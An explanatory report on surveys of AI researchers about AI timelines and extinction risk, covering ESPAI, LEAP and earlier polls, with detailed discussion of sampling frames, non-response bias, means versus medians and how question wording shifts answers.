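# Surveys of AI researchers and engineers on the pace and risks of AI progress

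## What a survey of AI researchers is

Surveys of AI researchers are questionnaires for people who build or study artificial intelligence. Most are about when machines will match human workers and how likely AI is to end in disaster. More recently, pollsters have also begun to ask respondents how much AI tools already speed up their work.

People survey AI researchers because no better method settles the questions about the future. Formal models exist, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists several whose median dates for human-level or transformative AI range from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Researchers know the technology, but that may not make them good at predicting it. The paper describes its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

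### Four instruments

In the best-known kind of survey, the organisers write to everyone who published a paper at certain conferences or in certain journals in a given year. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 round, whose results came out in September 2026. Most questions call for forecasts, many about events decades away.

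A standing forecasting panel surveys the same people repeatedly. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Many of their answers will be checked against a known measure. In the spring of 2026, panellists estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median estimates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These estimates can be checked against a benchmark kept by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can finish.

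AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each round instead of following a fixed panel, so a shift between two rounds can come from changed minds or from different respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Horowitz and co-authors (2022), reports a survey from late 2019 that combined the two designs. The team contacted new researchers and also went back to people who had answered in 2016. The returning group moved its date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the shift was not statistically significant.

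In a staff survey, a company polls its own employees, often only a small number, on how AI affects their work. The company usually asks about uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a worker's speed or the value of what they produce. Some of the results appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Surveys of technical workers cover similar topics but include programmers, engineers and researchers at many employers, so not all respondents are judging their own employer's product.

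These polls about work can also help with forecasting. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy institute RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction, recommend tracking researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them. They reason that if AI speeds up AI research, the effect should appear inside the laboratories first.

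### Why petitions and interviews are not polls

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each published a letter on the dangers of AI, and both collected many signatures. Such lists can't measure opinion in the field, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. They count those who agreed, and nobody records how many read the text and declined. Signers also accept wording that someone else chose, so a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and another who puts it at 60% may sign the same sentence.

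Interviews can capture the reasoning behind a view better than tick-box surveys, but they are worse at showing how common the view is. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities about systems that automate AI research. The interviewers chose the participants, so the share who held a given view describes only those 25 people. The same limit applies to the filmed conversations that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, a Czech news report by SMARTmania.

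Asking for numerical answers doesn't correct for self-selection among respondents. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from ESPAI about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but the wording and answer format also differed, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

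Some organisers mark the distinction by using a different word for a survey of experts. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) combines a poll of the US public, which started from randomly selected telephone numbers and addresses, with what it calls a "canvassing" of experts from around the world.

### The basic terms

A sampling frame is the list of people the organisers choose from when sending invitations. For the 2024 ESPAI, it consisted of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues. Getting more replies cannot make up for people missing from the list. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, repeats the organisers' warning that staff of the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at those venues.

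The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. If 549 people are invited and 170 reply, the rate is 31%. A low rate skews the results only if the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, an error called non-response bias.

Two definitions from ESPAI recur throughout this report. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the recent rounds, respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents put FAOL many decades after HLMI, even though the two milestones seem nearly identical as defined.

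The mean and median of the same survey answers can differ widely, which can confuse readers. Suppose five researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by five, or 17.6%. The median is the middle estimate when they are listed in order, or 5%. Four of the five researchers gave a figure below the mean. If the highest estimate dropped from 70% to 20%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would stay at 5%.

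Both averages are valid. The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it stays the same however high the highest answers are, but a few very high answers can pull the mean far above what most people answered. The 2023 ESPAI produced almost exactly the pattern of the toy example. On the extinction question that the Harvard organisers later borrowed, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could accurately report "one in twenty" or "about one in six" from the same data, so it is worth checking which average a headline uses.

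### From Michie's poll to the first ESPAI

Polls of this kind date back to at least 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at adult human level. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) places the poll at a lecture series in University College London. Ten years was chosen by 1%, twenty by 17%, fifty by 19%, and more than fifty by 25%. These published figures add up to 62%, so they don't account for everyone. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

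The next polls mainly showed how much the answers depend on who is asked. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 123 attendees voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. Three years later, 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), attended by people who pursue human-level AI directly, gave a machine an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The questions differed, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

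Müller and Bostrom, who collected these earlier results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), tried to get past the problem by sending a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They avoided loaded phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", and coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. Their definition set a lower bar than the one ESPAI later adopted, because a machine only had to match an ordinary person in most professions. Before naming a year, respondents ticked the research approaches most likely to lead to HLMI, which was meant to make them think about the question first. They could tick several approaches; 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's systems.

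| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability that HLMI turns out bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI and its impacts | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 21% |
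| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 31% |

The respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. They also estimated how soon after HLMI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, giving a median probability of 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

There is some reason to doubt the combined row, because two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and those people were much gloomier than the other groups. The often-repeated figure that experts see a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome is largely a result of this mix. In the two groups that Müller and Bostrom describe as technical, the figure was about one in five. The overall median year of 2040 is also the AGI group's median, and every other group gave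 a later date.

The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median. The form allowed any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could make the mean much later. Müller and Bostrom also excluded everyone who ticked "never". For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 respondents did so, and counting their answers as later than any year would push the median for that date past 2075.

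They also worried about people who thought the survey was misguided. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer; three did. Those three answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to be strong evidence.

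The first ESPAI, in 2016, dealt with the mix of groups by dropping hand-picked communities. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and did not mention the topic in the invitation. In aggregate, the 352 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061.

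Experts had probably not become more cautious while AI advanced quickly. The new definition required machines to beat humans at every task and do it more cheaply, which should make the predicted date later. Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex, thought the difference in respondents was the likelier explanation, since Müller and Bostrom had included what he called wackier branches of the field. Müller and Bostrom's table supports him only in part, because the 100 most-cited authors were a very mainstream group, and the 29 of them who replied still had a median estimate of 2050.

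### Forecasts, preferences and observations

Respondents report three sorts of thing in these surveys, often within one questionnaire, and each goes wrong in its own way.

A forecast is a claim about the future, such as the year when HLMI becomes feasible. A sincere forecast can turn out wrong if the respondent lacks foresight, but it can still be good evidence of what researchers believe. Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that even rough guesses are enough to refute a claim people had often made, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

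In 2023 AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. The answers are preferences, so no later event can show them to be false, but they can be insincere, influenced by the respondent's employer, or distorted by a poor set of options. Small conditions in the question can also affect the answers a great deal. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Without that instruction, someone who would welcome a worldwide slowdown might still choose against slower progress, for fear that only the more careful laboratories would slow down.

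An observation is a report of what the respondent has already seen. ESPAI also includes a question of this kind, which asks whether progress in the respondent's own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. These answers rely on memory and impression, which can be wrong. In the 2016 round the median career was six years long, so a typical respondent was comparing the last three years with the three before them. Uplift is even harder to judge, because an engineer who reports working twice as fast with AI has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Unlike a date for HLMI, though, such a claim can be checked now by timing people with and without the tool.

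Answers in one category can also be used to produce estimates in another. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated from that pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI. The figures are fairly close, but the projection assumes that respondents judged the distance covered accurately and that progress will continue at a constant pace.

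## Who is invited and who answers

Who ends up in any survey of published authors depends on whom the organisers email and which of those people choose to answer. AI Impacts decides whom to email but can only influence who answers, mostly with money and reminders.

### How AI Impacts builds its list

The 2023 round is documented in the most detail. AI Impacts selected everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. One co-authored paper was enough, so students qualified on the same terms as heads of large laboratories. Grace and colleagues report that this gave them about 21,800 names. They searched the papers and other sources and found email addresses for 20,066 people, or 92%. Messages to 1,607 of these addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked.

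Before writing to everyone, the organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they put the addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They estimated a median completion time of 16 minutes, which makes $50 worth nearly $190 an hour. Pay at that rate should attract some people who don't care about the subject, which would reduce the risk that only interested people reply.

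The organisers sent an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders, and closed the survey less than three weeks after the announcement. In 2022, repeated reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% after the first invitations to about 17%, according to Katja Grace in AI Impacts' FAQ. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

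| Round | Authors invited | Addresses | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| 2022 (June to August) | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 (October) | Six venues, 2022 | 20,066 (18,459 working) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 (December) | Six venues, 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

The number of addresses for 2022 is estimated from the response rate. AI Impacts wrote to only half the eligible authors that year because another team was surveying the other half.

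The response rate has fallen in every round, partly because the invitation lists have grown. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. The 2023 survey's rate was above the norm for its size. The 2024 list was about as long as the 2023 list, so length can't explain the latest drop.

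Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 round removed people they had invited by mistake, which cut the number of responses by 23%, from 2,052 to 1,580. Many of the 19,874 addresses presumably belonged to the wrong people too, so the response rate among eligible authors is uncertain. It is about 10% only if the wrongly invited people were as likely to respond as everyone else. AI Impacts describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own total for 2023 was higher.

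The 2023 survey tripled the number of venues, which could have made it hard to compare with earlier rounds. To check, Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four new venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were about three months apart. Their dates for FAOL were about six years apart, a small gap for a milestone that respondents placed roughly a century away.

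### What each respondent sees

AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, and most questions go to between 5 and 50% of them. In 2023, each respondent estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. Each respondent also saw one of three versions of a question about human extinction.

Grace suspects these smaller numbers have misled readers into thinking most people skipped the questions. Respondents answered an average of 96% of the main questions they saw. Even the question skipped most often, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, was answered by 90% of those who saw it. Because questions are assigned at random, the people who answer a given question are a fair sample of all respondents, though they may be a poor sample of everyone invited.

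In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey. Grace cites this to answer the suspicion that unconcerned researchers quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Her argument works for 2023 but is weaker for the previous round, which only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) completed.

The organisers also throw out answers that make no sense. For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the probability that the milestone has been reached can't be lower for a later year. In 2023 the organisers dropped 555 answers with falling probabilities, 568 incomplete ones and a smaller number with other faults, in total just under 8% of 17,793 answers.

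The organisers corrected some odd answers. For example, they changed "2033" to 10 if someone typed it in a field meant for a number of years. Unlike Müller and Bostrom, they also kept the answer "never", which they entered as 100 million years.

### Whether the people who answer differ from the rest

Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round for non-response bias by comparing public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

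The paper's abstract says most groups responded at similar rates, which seems generous. More reassuringly, the groups mostly agreed with one another. Neither citations nor time in the field made a significant difference to HLMI forecasts, and respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome. Women expected extreme outcomes, good or bad, less often, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Region mattered more. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave a higher median risk of extinction. More replies from them would have moved the overall results towards earlier dates and higher risk.

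Comparing people who answered with people who didn't can only reveal bias linked to publicly available information, such as age or citation count. Two professors of the same age with the same number of citations may disagree about whether machines will ever match human workers, and the one who finds the idea silly may ignore the invitation.

In an FAQ published on AI Impacts' blog on 31 October 2025, Grace responds mainly to the claim that people worried about AI are keener to take part and so inflate the risk figures. She accepts that they probably are keener, since a few wrote in to make sure that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction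 or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group.

This is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the mean or how many people gave high figures, because a minority can move both.

The paper also leaves unclear how much more pessimistic the committed respondents are. In one appendix table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In another table, the median for that outcome is 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. If the tables divide respondents in the same way, at least one is wrong, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% must have a median above 10%.

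Several of Grace's other arguments concern whether people knew what the survey was about when they were invited. The invitation listed the organisers' affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have guessed that risk would come up. In 2022 she tried different combinations of names and logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction from AI. Response rates showed no sensible pattern. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, and even equal response rates would not show that the logos had no effect on who answered, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics.

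In the 2023 survey, 492 people, or 15% of those who opened it, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the form required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. Even if some left because of that page, there were too few of them to change the results much.

Grace also points to consistency over time. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both the 2016 and 2023 rounds, although the 2016 round had a higher response rate. The 2024 results, which came out after she wrote this, weaken the argument. The response rate dropped to 10%, and the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have become more worried, but a change in who answered could also explain the rise.

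Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would presumably make human-level AI look closer than it is. Some of this selection would happen before anyone is invited, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career in it. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't reveal this, since both groups work in the field.

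Grace suggests testing for non-response bias in a future round by paying some people much more than $50. If the extra money brought in many more respondents and their opinions matched everyone else's, that bias would be a much smaller worry.

### The University College London survey

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed even more people, 4,260 AI researchers, and published the results in 2025. Press reports compared their findings with ESPAI's. According to Portfolio, only 3% of researchers in a study of more than 4,000, apparently this one, named existential risk as their primary concern when asked an open-ended question. As Portfolio notes, that doesn't refute ESPAI, because someone can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else day to day. The studies also used different samples.

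Grace criticizes how the London team built its sample. The survey's response rate was 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations, compared with a rate of 15% for the 2023 ESPAI. She adds that the team did not make clear how it chose whom to survey and does not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

Grace is judging a rival survey, so some caution is in order, but anyone can check these points. Another of her complaints, that the London team had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, now looks awkward because her own 2024 round later excluded 23% of its responses. Readers can learn little from an exclusion rate until the organisers explain whom they removed. AI Impacts had a clear reason for its exclusions, since those people should never have been invited.

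### What non-response could do to a result

The possible damage from non-response can be worked out. In the 2024 round about 10% of those invited responded, and 51% of those who answered the extinction questions gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. Suppose for simplicity that the 10% rate applies to these questions too. The share of all invited people who hold that view is then

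0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × (the share among those who stayed silent).

Suppose about 10% of the people invited to a survey respond, and about half of those respondents hold a particular view. The share of all invitees who hold it could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondents do, to about 95%, if all of them do. With one to two thousand respondents, the usual margin of error would be only two or three percentage points, but it assumes that respondents are a random draw from those invited. More respondents would shrink the margin of error but would narrow the 5-to-95% range only if the response rate also rose. At a 4% response rate, the range would be about 2% to 98%, regardless of the number of respondents.

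Neither extreme is believable. The lower one would require everyone who holds the view to have replied, but only about one in nineteen of the others. It is more useful to ask what happens if one side is somewhat more willing to respond.

Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 342 hold a particular view and 658 do not. If about 15% of those who hold the view reply and about 7.5% of the others do, the organisers receive 51 replies from the first group and 49 from the second. They would report that 51% hold the view, although the true share is 34%. In general, if *s* is the share among respondents and holders of the view are *k* times as likely to respond as others, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

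| How likely holders of the view are to respond, compared with others | True share when the survey shows 51% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| Twice | 34% |
| Three times | 26% |

Nobody knows the value of *k*. The gaps AI Impacts found between industry and academia, and between men and women, correspond to factors of roughly 1.5, so a similar factor for opinion is plausible. But the invitation left out the part about risk, which made it harder for people to decide whether to respond based on their opinions about it. Even if *k* were three, about a quarter of the researchers would hold the view, far too many to call it a fringe position.

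In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them cited consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI progress. Grace says this tiny poll could suggest that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, but she thinks that unlikely and adds that the effect would be small even if it were true. The same arithmetic supports her on the size of the effect. If all of those people reject the view in the example and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true share falls from 51% to about 46%. Twelve volunteers are too few to show whether the real proportion who stay away because of their opinions is lower than 10%, as she expects, or higher.

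The audience at the Harvard event knew the topic and chose to come, which may have raised their answers. Their median answer fell in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023, though self-selection may explain only part of that gap. The organisers had no invitation list, so they couldn't calculate a response rate or look up people who didn't attend. ESPAI's results may also be biased, but AI Impacts can put limits on that bias, which nobody can do for a self-selected audience.

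### Why company researchers are missing

Staff of the leading AI companies are often missing from these surveys. Many are never invited, because their employers now publish less at the six venues used to compile the invitation list. In the 2023 comparison, invited industry researchers also answered less often than academics did.

The second problem is fairly easy to correct. If industry staff make up 30% of non-respondents and only 18% of respondents, which is about the ratio Grace and colleagues found, the organisers can give each industry answer more weight. In 2023 this would have changed little, because industry and academic respondents had much the same views on risk. But weighting can't recover the views of people who were never invited. The category "industry" also covers every kind of company, so agreement between industry and academic respondents is weak evidence of what staff think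 at the few firms building the most advanced systems.

The gap is only partial, because someone who published from a university in 2023 and then joined one of these companies would still have been on the list for 2024, provided the old address worked. It is hard to say which way the missing answers would move the results. Company researchers may see new models months before anyone else, which could make their forecasts better informed. But people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to take such jobs, and company researchers have a financial stake in that progress. Surveys that companies run among their own staff reach these researchers but have other problems.

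### How LEAP chooses its panel

The organisers of a standing panel can approach company researchers directly, without depending on a publication list. The Forecasting Research Institute puts LEAP's questions to superforecasters, members of the public, and experts it selects for their standing in fields such as computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy.

A panel fills some of the gaps in an author survey, but it gives the institute more discretion over whom to invite. AI Impacts' rule about six venues is crude, but anyone who applies it will get nearly the same list, whereas two organisers asked to name the leading AI experts would probably choose different panels. A panel also needs people willing to answer long questionnaires repeatedly, which may favour those who already enjoy forecasting.

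The make-up of the panel matters even more for some of LEAP's questions, because the panellists' own opinions determine the correct answer. One question asked respondents to predict what share of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average expert predicted 23%, according to the institute's report, as quoted in a comment under *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If the institute had recruited a different panel, the correct answer in 2030 could be different even if AI developed in the same way.

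## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Even if everyone invited to a survey replied, the results would still depend on how the questions were worded. A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The largest known framing effect in surveys of AI researchers is in ESPAI, where people asked when AI could do every job give dates more than half a century later than people asked when it could do every task.

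### Every task or every job

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). Both definitions require unaided machines to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers", and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". They differ in how they describe the work, which is "every task" for HLMI and "all occupations" for FAOL.

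| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The two groups also disagreed about the near future. In 2023, the group asked about HLMI gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, while the group asked about FAOL gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2037.

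The gap is odd because a job is made up of tasks. A nurse takes blood, lifts patients, notices when someone is getting worse and decides what to do next. If machines did each of these better and more cheaply, no part of the job would be left for the nurse, since coordinating the tasks is also a task. HLMI should therefore imply FAOL, or very nearly so. FAOL could even come first, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

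Because different people answered the two questions, this gap could appear even if every respondent was consistent. But random assignment should give the two groups much the same views, so a gap this large must come from the questions.

### Why jobs get later dates

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round couldn't explain it either. The preprint of the 2023 paper lists several possible causes, and other answers from the survey help test some of them.

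One possible explanation for the gap is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. The FAOL group gave 10% by 2037. For disruption alone to explain that difference, it would have to prevent about two thirds of the successes otherwise expected by 2037, only 14 years after the survey. It's hard to believe that many AI researchers expect that.

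While testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also came to suspect that people picture physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks. This fits poorly with another answer from the FAOL group. When asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they gave 91 answers in computing and mathematics, 77 in science, 56 in healthcare and 49 in management. If manual work were the main obstacle, builders and plumbers would probably be near the top. Respondents also expected that in 17 years a machine would be able to wire a new house. The list of jobs isn't conclusive, though, because the FAOL group had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of computing.

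Some respondents probably misread the question as being about deployment. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a world in which machines have already taken the jobs, which would depend on investment, regulation and customers as well as the technology. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their published review for RAND, writing that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents hurrying through a questionnaire could make it too.

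The order of the questions may also matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named one of the last jobs they expected to become automatable and estimated a date for it. It would have been inconsistent to then give an earlier date for all jobs together. The HLMI group was not asked these questions about specific jobs.

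Respondents in the 2016 round expected AI research to be the last occupation on the list to be automated, in about 80 years. Scott Alexander wondered on Slate Star Codex whether researchers put their own job last because they know its difficulties in detail, while writing a bestseller looks simple from outside. If so, thinking about particular jobs could push dates later. But he also noticed that respondents expected all jobs to be automated some 40 years after AI research, and he doubted that an unlisted job could explain the gap.

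Thinking about specific work doesn't always produce late dates, though. In 2023 respondents put the most distant specific task, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, only 27 years away. Late dates may therefore come more from searching for the hardest job than from picturing a particular one.

The 2023 answers can't show how much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts comes from the order of the questions and how much from misreading, because everyone in the FAOL group saw the questions about jobs first. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the FAOL question on its own and asking others to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

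### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts runs a second experiment on wording in every round. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, give the number of years until a milestone becomes that likely. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. Respondents keep the same format throughout the survey.

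Someone with a firm view should give matching answers in both formats. A respondent who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years would answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years.

In 2023, respondents who named years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally in the combined forecast.

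Part of the effect may come from the dates in the question. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years may take them as a hint about the plausible range, and so give the earliest date only a modest probability. They can also put most of the probability after 50 years without saying when they expect the milestone. If someone answers 5%, 10% and 30%, AI Impacts estimates the year with a 50% chance by fitting a curve to the three answers and extending it.

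### Whether researchers have a settled forecast

Small changes in a question would hardly affect respondents' answers if they had worked out a forecast beforehand. Alexander concluded from the gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2016 results that it is "hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this". That gap isn't the best evidence for his conclusion, because a researcher who reads FAOL as including adoption would see the two milestones as different events and could have a firm forecast for each.

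Comparing the two answer formats gives better evidence, because the event is the same in both. Some of the 17-year difference may come from the curve fitting, but the rest suggests that many respondents make up their forecasts as they answer. The 2016 answers on full automation of labor (FAOL) also look like rough guesses, since the medians Grace and colleagues report are 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

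Respondents may also have trouble with questions that require an unfamiliar kind of estimate. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of some input, such as funding, had been available. Surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% means that AI would have made no progress with half as much of one input, which is hard to believe, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

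Comparisons over time are still more reliable than any single date, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant when Grace and colleagues tested them among respondents given the fixed-probability format. The question format alone makes a bigger difference than the 13-year change in HLMI, but it can't have caused that change, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years.

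Even the direction of change can depend on the question. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The HLMI results alone would suggest that opinion had barely changed, while the FAOL results alone would suggest that researchers had become much more cautious.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

Wording also affects the risk figures, though less. In the 2023 round, each respondent saw one of three direct questions about extinction. The general version was about the probability that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or take away its power in a similarly lasting and serious way. Another added a time limit of 100 years, and the third was about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems.

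The best-known result is that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. AI Impacts, which summarizes this range as "a third to a half", explains that it covers four questions, though people sometimes take it to cover only the three direct ones. The other question asked about the overall value of the future after HLMI. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives a range of about 41% to 51% for the direct questions alone.

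The question about the overall future therefore produced the lowest share. That is a little surprising, since "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction, and respondents had to assume that HLMI already existed. The format may have kept the answers down, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and could only give points to disaster by taking them from something else. A question only about extinction requires a single number.

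The question about losing control produced the highest median answer, 10%, compared with 5% for the others, according to the AI Impacts FAQ. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. A likely reason for the higher answer is that naming a particular route makes the disaster easier to imagine.

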